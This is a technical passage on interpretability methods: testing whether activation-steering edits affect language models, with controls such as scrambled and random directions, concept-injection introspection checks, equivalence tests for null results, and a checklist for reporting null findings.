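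The main test estimates a vector for each option letter from activations under cues that name different options. The difference between two of these vectors, scaled to length one, gives a direction v from one cue to the other. On new questions, the estimated vectors accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the squared length of the activation differences. The study then either erased the component of the stream along v or replaced it with the component from a run with the other cue. It made these edits at the last token of the question prompt, in layer 2 or 3. It chose the layer by how well the vectors fitted there, not by the edits' effects, and fixed all its rules before opening the test data.

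In a development check, the written explanation stayed the same in 35 of 36 cells. One deliberately large edit at the same place changed the text, so the code worked. Eftekharizadeh notes, however, that this doesn't show that the tested edits are large enough to affect the text. The results below use the study's continuous measure, on which 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself.

| Direction erased | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
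|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.0000 | 0.0028 |
| Fitted to scrambled labels, mean of three runs | −0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| Random, with the activations' covariance, mean of three runs | 0.0046 | −0.0007 |

Erasing the cue direction had no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama-3.2-3B it had the largest effect in the study, 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue, and this clearly exceeded the random direction's effect in all three runs. The result would have passed with only the random control, but a direction fitted to the same activation differences with scrambled option labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The result failed because the study had required the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for this share to be below half.

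Despite the failure, the cue direction did reliably better than the scrambled one in two of the three runs, by about 0.001. The scrambled null may also be too strict. Its direction is still a weighted sum of the original activation differences, and the option vectors account for most of those differences. Erasing this direction probably removes some information about the cue as well, even though the direction doesn't correspond to the right pair of options. A null fitted to prompts that differ in something unrelated to the cue would help to show whether the scrambled null is too strict.

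### Equal directions, unequal edits

Edits can differ in size even when every direction is scaled to length one. Erasing removes the component h · v, so if the stream has a component of 10 along one direction and 3 along another, the first edit is more than three times as large. Eftekharizadeh measured the sizes of the edits after applying them and compared the medians.

| Comparison | Size of the null's edit relative to the cue's |
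|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, erasing, scrambled labels | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, erasing, random direction | About 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, erasing, scrambled labels | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, erasing, random direction | 3.3 to 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, replacing, scrambled labels | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, replacing, random direction | 0.08 to 0.09 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled direction's effect was not due to a larger edit. In Qwen3-8B, the edits were larger for both nulls than for the cue direction, which could explain why the nulls had larger effects.

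Llama-3.2-1B, which the study added later, is the only model that passed. Replacing the component along the cue direction had an effect of 0.00047, and replacing it along the scrambled direction had only 16 to 23 per cent of that effect. But the scrambled direction's edit was little more than a third as large. If effects are proportional to edit size, an edit of equal size would have had roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the effect, which is no longer a clear pass. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and the unequal edits but does not correct for the difference.

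Results from the same model show why the study kept a separate test set. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

### Neutral and sham donors

An earlier part of the study patched activations from the pass that answers the question into the pass that explains the answer. The patch had an effect of 0.194 when the donor's cue named the original option and 0.189 when it named another. The average, 0.19, is the effect of patching in either donor. Half the difference, about −0.003, is the part that depends on what the cue says, so nearly all of the apparent transfer was generic. Eftekharizadeh traced this generic effect to misaligned positions, which had put activations from the cue's tokens onto tokens of the question.

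The corrected version used a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". The difference between the two cue donors was then −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. A sham donor, whose expert recommended an option that didn't exist, had a generic effect of −0.053, about ten times that of the neutral version. A study that used the sham as its main condition could have confidently reported a meaningless transfer effect.

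### What a failed control supports

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed control supports only the conclusion "not established". It can't show that explanations don't use the cue, because the model could use it at another position, in another layer or in a form that the edit doesn't affect.

The study's own measure shows that the explanation pass responds to the cue, or at least to whether the cue agrees with the answer, which changes at the same time. The divisor in the study's scale is the effect of changing the cue, measured as the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction. It is positive only if changing the cue changes the prediction, and in one development test the divergence was 0.074. The failed edits therefore show only that very little of this response passes through the directions and places that the study edited.

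One possible reason for this is that the edit changes the stream at one position, but the cue's tokens remain in the prompt and later positions can attend to them directly. Replacing the whole vector at the edited position would show how much any edit there could achieve. The study's positive control used a differently worded cue and ranked components of the network by their effect on the answer. It found that 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect. This confirms that the ranking method can find a strong effect on an answer, but it doesn't test whether an edit at one position can change an explanation.

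In another respect, the rule is too cautious. For Qwen3-1.7B, the interval for the effect of erasing the cue direction runs from −0.0029 to 0.0030, which is good evidence that the average effect of this edit is less than about 0.3 per cent of the cue's own effect. "Not established" is the right verdict on whether explanations use the cue, but it omits this evidence about the edit itself.

### Function vectors and natural activation changes

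A vector can also have an effect only because it is much larger than any the model produces itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task. Each prompt gives ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and then a new word. A second version shuffles the answers among the examples, so the task is no longer clear. The paper builds the function vector from the average outputs of a few attention heads on unshuffled prompts, adds it at the last token of the shuffled prompt, and measures how much the correct answer gains relative to a wrong one.

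The paper first established a reference effect by replacing the last token's activation, in the tested layer and every later one, with the activation from the correct prompt. The model then preferred the correct answer on all 64 prompts in both settings. The table gives other effects as a share of this one.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
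|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference, enlarged in the same way | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
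| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The paper concludes that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model would naturally have at that layer. The near-zero effect of patching in the correct activation supports this.

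The failure at natural size is weaker evidence. If the effect were proportional to the length of the vector, the expected share in Qwen would be 0.544 / 77, or 0.007, which is what the paper measured. In Llama it would be 0.032, which lies within the measured interval of −0.002 to 0.035. We would expect the same result from an ordinary vector at a small size, so by itself it isn't evidence of a different mechanism at full strength. A success at 77 times the natural size is also little evidence of an experiment's power at the natural size.

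As a positive control, the reference effect confirms that the prompts and the scoring work. It doesn't show that an edit at the tested layer can have an effect, because measuring it also replaces the activation after the last layer, so the logits for the first answer token must match those of the correct prompt. The full-strength function vector provides evidence that an edit at the tested layer can have an effect.

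In Llama, the function vector for the tense task clearly helped, while control vectors of equal length did not. In Qwen, the vector for another task did at least as well as the tense vector, so the tense vector's success there is no evidence that it carries information about the task. The paper tested one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked there, so this difference may not hold for the two model families in general.

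### Questions whose answer is plainly no

In concept injection, even a vector with the right content may make a model answer "yes" for the wrong reason. *Introspection or confusion* repeated a version of an experiment that Anthropic had run on its Claude models. It added a vector for text in capital letters to Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, and measured the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No". Without the vector, the model always denied noticing an injected thought. As the vector's strength increased, the logit difference rose and the answer eventually changed. The difference also rose on a control question whose answer should always be no, with the same pattern across layers. Random vectors had a similar effect.

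At a strength of about 6, the model answered "Yes" to the question about injected thoughts and "No" to the control question. Someone who compared only those answers would have reported introspection. The sweep shows that both gaps were rising and that the gap for the question about injected thoughts had crossed zero first.

Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy*, made the same comparison with 14 open models, 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The control questions were factual, such as whether the Earth is flat. Sridharan's score is

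score = shift on the injection question − shift on the factual question

where each shift is the change in the gap between "Yes" and "No" that the injection causes. The average score was 0.013, with an interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Some models had large scores in opposite directions, however, including +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. With only 14 models and differences of that size, the average for open models in general is uncertain by at least 1 in either direction. The narrow interval can therefore describe only these particular models, and an average near zero doesn't mean that the effect is near zero in each of them.

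In the accompanying statistics, Sridharan also reports how much of the variation in the injection shift the factual shift explains, and treats a value near 1 as a sign that little room remains for introspection. But that value would be 1 even if the injection shift were always twice the factual shift, so the difference between the shifts is the more useful measure.

In another test, Sridharan asked the models about a named concept and injected either that concept or a very different one. Models that could detect which concept was injected should have said "yes" more readily when the two matched, but none of the 14 showed a significant difference. Sridharan also reversed the questions so that the correct answer was "yes", for example by asking whether the Earth is round. A simple bias towards "yes" would strengthen that answer, but large gaps between "yes" and "no" tended to shrink towards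 zero whichever answer was initially favoured. The injections seem to make models less certain, which looks like a push towards "yes" when the usual answer is a confident "no".

bamdad also found that, at the corrected strength, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct never named the right concept but claimed to notice a thought in 47 per cent of injected trials and in none without an injection. bamdad takes this as a sign that the model registers the disturbance. There was no control question, however, so general uncertainty could explain the result equally well.

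### Replies from the defenders

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* argues that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can introspect. Injecting "cat" into an earlier part of the conversation raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150 to 0.522 per cent, or by about 1.25 in log-odds. The model's written answer still denied the injection, as vgel shows in the full account. *Latent Introspection* reports that giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in such a model raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 per cent.

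The low false-positive rate shows that the added information alone doesn't make the model output "yes", but an injection could still make the model more likely to output "yes" to any question. Control questions test for this, but Sridharan warns against comparing them by probability, which saturates when the model assigns almost all of it to "no".

In a reply to Sridharan's post, vgel objected that Sridharan's code keeps steering while the model answers, so the vector can directly raise the probability of words. vgel instead steers only an earlier part of the conversation and turns the vector off before the question. The injection can then affect the answer only through the cached keys and values. vgel's strongest evidence is that the model can still identify the injected concept, which neither a bias towards "yes" nor general uncertainty would explain.

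Turning the vector off is a good answer to the objection that the vector simply makes the model say the concept's name. Sridharan's failed matching test doesn't refute this answer, since the vector was still active in that test. But the experiment still needs control questions, because edited keys and values can also make the model less certain about unrelated matters.

A reader who repeated the test from *Introspection or confusion* on Gemma 2 models got mixed results. For the concept "sandwich", the injection moved the answer about injected thoughts more than the control answer, but for "water" the two answers moved closely together. The answers separated in more cases in the larger model, which has 27 billion parameters, and concept vectors had stronger effects than random vectors of the same length. The reader found no consistent difference inside the model between cases where the answers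 separated and cases where they moved together.

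## When a null result supports the claim of no effect

Suppose an edit has passed every check so far. The saved activations show αv in the right place, and an intervention known to work shifts the logit gap when run through the same code. The edit itself shifts the gap by an average of 0.03 over 400 prompts, and a significance test gives p = 0.13. The test doesn't support the claim that the edit has no effect.

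### What a high p-value leaves open

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect is zero. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that the calculation can't measure how likely it is that there is no effect, because it assumes there is none. A high p-value may only mean that the experiment was small. For example, 25 prompts with an average shift of 0.12 and the same spread give almost the same p-value, 0.15, but those data are compatible with a true shift of 0.25. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists poor experimental design as another cause of non-significant results, and a hook at the wrong position is an example.

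Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles that mentioned a non-significant finding, for their paper *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*. They estimate that 76 to 85 per cent of such articles present the finding as an absence of effect, counting softer wordings such as "similar". Only 4 to 8 per cent explicitly discuss the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. None of the 599 articles specified the smallest effect that would matter. The paper did not cover interpretability research, which often uses the same tests.

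### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because the effect could always be too small for the experiment to measure. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends testing instead whether the effect is smaller than Δ, the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher chooses Δ before seeing the data.

If the shifts on n prompts have mean m and standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is

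SE = s / √n

The minimum detectable effect is the true effect that the experiment would find significant 80 per cent of the time:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. An experiment whose minimum detectable effect is larger than Δ will often miss effects that matter.

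An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one of whether m is clearly above −Δ and one of whether it is clearly below +Δ:

t_lower = (m + Δ) / SE

t_upper = (m − Δ) / SE

With a few hundred prompts, the effect counts as too small to matter if t_lower is above 1.65 and t_upper is below −1.65. This is the same as the 90 per cent confidence interval, m ± 1.65 × SE, lying between −Δ and +Δ. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each one-sided test uses the full 5 per cent level.

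In the example, the mean shift is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Suppose the researcher chose Δ = 0.1 in advance. A shift of 0.1 in the logit gap would move the probability of one option in a two-way choice from 50 to about 52.5 per cent.

- The standard error is 0.4 / √400 = 0.02.
- The minimum detectable effect is 0.056.
- The test statistics are 6.5 and −3.5.
- The 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.063.

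The result passes, so the researcher can say that the average shift on prompts like these is smaller than 0.1 in either direction. With a different sample size or mean, the result could fail the test against the same bound.

| Prompts | Mean shift | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict with Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.03 | −0.003 to 0.063 | −0.009 to 0.069 | Too small to matter, and perhaps zero |
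| 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.020 to 0.040 | 0.018 to 0.042 | Too small to matter, but not zero |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.087 to 0.153 | 0.081 to 0.159 | Not zero, and perhaps large enough to matter |
| 40 | 0.03 | −0.077 to 0.137 | −0.098 to 0.158 | Inconclusive |

With 40 prompts the experiment could not have passed at all. Even if the mean had been exactly zero, the 90 per cent interval would have reached 0.107 on both sides. Lakens gives a formula for planning the sample size, which for paired prompts and a true effect of zero becomes

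n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (s / Δ)²

For an 80 per cent chance of passing, this gives 137 prompts with Δ = 0.1 and 548 with Δ = 0.05.

Halsey also describes the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two specific effect sizes fit the data. In the example, a true shift of zero fits about 150 times better than a shift of 0.1, and Halsey cites 32 as a threshold for strong evidence. The data are strong evidence against a shift of 0.1, but they are no evidence against a shift of 0.05, which fits almost twice as well as zero. A Bayes factor replaces the single alternative with a range of effect sizes, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, so its value depends on that range.

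### Choosing the bound

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing Δ set it to the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. Intervention studies usually have a better basis, because the effect of changing the prompt gives a natural scale. If rewriting the prompt shifts the gap by 4, a researcher might decide that anything below 5 per cent of that, or 0.2, is too small to explain the behaviour. However Δ is chosen, it has to be larger than the noise floor for an average.

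Some papers report the tightest bound their data support instead of fixing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tests equivalence because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. To avoid choosing a bound, it reports |m| + 1.65 × SE, which is 0.063 in the worked example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, since they rule out larger effects without showing that the remaining ones are negligible. It treats one of its own results, with a bound of ±0.427, as inconclusive. Reporting the tightest bound is sound because readers can compare it with the effect size they consider important. It would be unsound to declare 0.07 the smallest effect worth detecting after seeing that the interval ends at 0.063.

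*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much a finding of equivalence can depend on the chosen bound. It compares ways of selecting experts in a mixture-of-experts model by their effect on the model's loss. With a bound of 0.02, five of ten pairs of designs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. To check the measurement, the paper added a different kind of selector whose loss was lower by 0.033, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.041 to −0.025. That selector correctly fails the test at 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, the loosest bound in the paper, so a pass at 0.05 doesn't rule out a measurable difference in loss.

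The minimum detectable effect helps in planning an experiment, but once the results are in, the interval is a better guide to which effects can be ruled out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) accepts a non-significant result as a "bounded absence" only for effects above the design's minimum detectable effect. That is a useful safeguard against overclaiming, but in the worked example it would rule out a shift of 0.06, which lies inside the 90 per cent interval.

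### Counting independent observations

All these formulas assume independent prompts. Suppose the 400 prompts are 50 questions, each in eight wordings, and the shifts for two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 7 × 0.5), to 0.042, and the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.041 to 0.101, so the result no longer passes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges this problem in its own data, where 195 measurements came from 75 prompts. Its stated minimum detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations would rise to about 0.54 if only the prompts counted as independent. Resampling whole questions, as Kirin does, gives intervals that account for this grouping.

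Repeating the same prompts adds even less. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) bases an equivalence test on three runs per condition, which differed only because the server's arithmetic varied. One comparison gave an effect size above 30 standard deviations because the runs hardly differed. The paper warns against taking that number literally and recommends a paired test on its 5,000 individual problems. That test was not possible because each problem's results were not linked across conditions. Saving every outcome with its prompt ID keeps that link.

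### Zero changes in a hundred trials

When no answer changes, the usual interval runs from 0 to 0. The researcher can instead find the highest rate of change that would still produce no changes 5 per cent of the time. If each of n independent trials has probability p of a change, all n stay the same with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

With 0 changes in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials, for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* instead recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. For 99 per cent confidence, it replaces the 3 with about 4.6.

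A hundred greedy runs of one prompt count as a single trial, however, because they should all give the same answer. The limit also applies only to the outcome the researcher counted. The medical guidance advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for adverse effects before trusting a count of zero. For a model edit, the equivalent is to check whether the logit gaps were small enough for the edit to change an answer.

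### Steering a model's attitude to risk

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, reported a null result that shows how hard these distinctions can be to draw in practice. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less after a loss they have realized by closing the account.

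Walsh and Barkett recorded the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 756 pairs of prompts that described an outcome as realized or as still open. They subtracted the average activation at layer 18 for the open prompts from the average for the realized ones to get a direction. The direction generalized to the 324 pairs reserved for testing behaviour, where the realized version projected further along it in 80.6 per cent of pairs. They then scaled the direction to length one and added multiples of it at the last token position while the model answered the 648 prompts in those pairs. Positive multiples pushed towards "realized". Each answer was supposed to be two whole numbers, a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5.

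| Strength | Prompts compared with baseline | Mean change in wager | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 478 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | 476 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | 483 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero for both numbers at every strength. Walsh and Barkett conclude that Gemma represents realization but that this direction does not reliably control its choices.

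The evidence does rule out some explanations. The direction carries information about realization, including on the steered prompts. The zero medians also rule out an edit that moves most of the scorable answers the same way. But up to half the wagers could have risen without moving the median from zero, and the positive means show that some wagers changed.

It is also unlikely that the steering code failed to change the model. In a separate run, Walsh and Barkett had Gemma label each prompt as "realized" or "paper" and compared the log-probabilities of the two labels. Gemma labelled about 78 of the 648 prompts (0.120) as realized at strength −100, 91 (0.140) without steering and 128 (0.198) at +100. Comparing log-probabilities involves no sampling, so the steering must have affected the output.

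They call this run a positive control, but it is a weak one for the main result. It used a different direction, fitted to all the pairs, including the test prompts. Some prompts contained their instructions twice. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, and without a matched null, the shift could have come from a general disturbance. Most importantly, the run did not test whether the wagers and ratings can show an effect. An instruction to bet cautiously would have tested the scoring, and a steering vector known to change risk-taking would have tested the whole experiment.

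Walsh and Barkett argue that the edit was not simply too weak, because even a weak edit should have opposite effects at opposite strengths. That is true on average, but noise and rounding to whole numbers can easily hide a small reversal. They also tested only one negative strength, −50, which is tied for the smallest magnitude in the sweep. In the wagers, the part of the change that reverses sign between −50 and +50 is −2.3 francs, while the part that is the same at both strengths is +9.5 francs.

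The risk ratings look less like a null result. Among the steered runs, they fall steadily from +0.094 at −50 to −0.080 at +150, so steering towards "realized" goes with less risk-taking, as realizing a loss does in people. The trend may be an accident, since every row uses the same baseline and slightly different prompts drop out of each. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge the lack of confidence intervals for the steering results as a limitation. Fitting a slope to each prompt's ratings and resampling the prompts would test whether the trend is real.

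The edit may also have been too small to show an effect. On the test prompts, realized and paper versions differed by 137 on average along the direction. If that figure uses the same unit vector, the edits ranged from about 36 to 109 per cent of this natural difference. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, function vectors at the natural size had almost no effect. But in other experiments in the same paper, a single local edit did redirect the later computation, so a natural-sized edit is sometimes enough.

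Missing answers are another problem, because between 25 and 27 per cent of the prompts dropped out of each comparison. At −50, 222 of the 648 answers did not contain exactly two numbers. The failure rate was 49 per cent for prompts written by one model and 21 per cent for those written by another. If the edit had changed the wager by 100 francs on the missing quarter, the average over all prompts would have moved by about 25 francs, more than any change in the table.

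Several explanations therefore remain. The edit may have been too weak, or at the wrong layer or position. Its effect may be small, may differ in direction between prompts, or may be in the answers that dropped out. Gemma may also not use this information when it picks a number, the explanation Walsh and Barkett favour. They claim the null result only for this model and configuration. Comparing the probabilities of the possible wagers and ratings with and without the edit would be an easy next step, because it can detect shifts too small to change the written numbers.

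### Steering often fails, and not everywhere alike

A genuine null result wouldn't be surprising, because steering works unevenly even in careful studies. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, without changing the activations. They measured the weight models gave to true answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With DoLa, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.52 in Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 in Pythia 6.9B, but it stayed at 0.49 in Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B.

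The original DoLa study tested only the first Llama family, where the method works. It also added up scores that were not log-probabilities, which raised the result for Llama 7B from 0.52 to 0.64. The effectiveness of function vectors and task vectors, which edit activations, unlike DoLa, also varied widely between models, even though Da Silva and colleagues searched every layer for the best place to add them.

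Results also vary within one model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering tended to be more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. If a vector scores badly on both measures, a null result is better evidence about the vector than about the behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the usable range of strengths differs between behaviours and between models, so a strength that works for one may not work for another. Its table of side effects records statistically insignificant effects as zero, which may be good enough for forecasting but doesn't show that those effects are absent.

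*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, with an interval from 0.105 to 0.144, over 109 settings. Gains stayed near zero for control vectors of the same length, vectors made from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The average leaves out settings with a strength of zero, so it describes steering where the researchers chose to apply it. The result shows that a well-controlled experiment can find a specific effect, which makes a null result from the same kind of experiment easier to believe.

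Small experiments provide little evidence that an intervention has no effect. Kirin's last attempt to steer a looped model towards correct answers used an adapter trained by reinforcement learning. On 12 held-out tasks with four samples each, the model gave 23 correct answers out of 48 with the adapter, 22 with a random direction and 21 with no steering. Even if all the answers were independent, the minimum detectable difference would be nearly 30 percentage points. Kirin calls a result "unresolved" when its interval can neither show an effect nor rule one out, and that term fits this result well.

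Even in a big sample, large effects on individual prompts can cancel out in the average. The worked example's mean of 0.03 and standard deviation of 0.4 would result if the edit raised the gap by 0.4 on 215 prompts and lowered it by 0.4 on the other 185. The equivalence test would pass, although the gap on every prompt had changed by four times the bound. This could happen in practice, since steering can push some inputs in the opposite direction from the intended one.

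To check whether positive and negative shifts are canceling out, the researcher can compare their spread with that produced by a matched null on the same prompts. A much wider spread under the tested vector suggests real effects that cancel. The researcher can then look for a feature of the prompts that predicts the sign of the shift, such as which answer the model preferred beforehand, and confirm it on new prompts. New prompts are needed because searching the original data for a subgroup that shows an effect would nearly always turn one up, even if the vector has no effect.

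### From the observed pattern to the next test

| Observed pattern | Likeliest cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Logits identical to the last bit, even with a huge edit | The edit never reaches the model, or the baseline contains it too | Restart the program and subtract saved activations |
| Activations show the huge edit, but the logits are identical | The measured logits can't depend on that place or direction | Check the position and layer, then edit earlier |
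| A huge edit works, but the tested one gives exactly zero | Rounding erased the edit | Compare the stored vectors and rerun in fp32 |
| The effect shrinks as the batch size grows | The hook edits only some of the prompts | Compare each prompt's shift at batch sizes one and eight |
| Logit changes no larger than the noise floor | Rounding noise, or a very small effect | Average over more prompts or use higher precision |
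| The logit gap shifts, but no answer changes | The gaps are too wide for this edit | Report the shift and test questions closer to a tie |
| The shift has the same sign at +α and −α | General disturbance or malformed answers | Run matched nulls and count the failures at each strength |
| The positive control shows no effect either | The experiment is insensitive or broken | Fix the prompts, code or measure before testing any new vector |
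| Mean near zero with an interval wider than the bound | Too few independent prompts | Add prompts without changing the strength |
| Mean near zero, but a wider spread than under matched nulls | Effects that cancel | Predict the sign on new prompts |
| Interval inside the bound, spread no wider than under matched nulls, and a positive control of that size detected | The model is insensitive to this edit | Test other layers, positions and directions before making a broader claim |

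### What to report beside a null

A paper that claims an intervention has no effect should give:

- the model, layer, positions, direction and strengths to which the claim applies;
- the size of the edit in the stored activations, relative to the residual stream and to natural differences between prompts;
- the results of the zero-strength and liveness checks;
- the number format, batch size, software versions and noise floor;
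- the smallest effect that a positive control produced and the experiment detected;
- the results for matched nulls, with the size of their edits;
- the number of independent prompts or questions, and how repeated measurements group within them;
- the smallest effect worth detecting, the reason for it, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the data;
- the minimum detectable effect, the mean shift and its 90 and 95 per cent intervals;
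- the spread of the shifts, and how many prompts moved each way;
- the number of answers that could not be scored at each strength, including zero;
- every strength, layer and direction that the researcher tried, with every correction made after seeing a result;
- the outcome for each prompt in each condition, linked by prompt ID.
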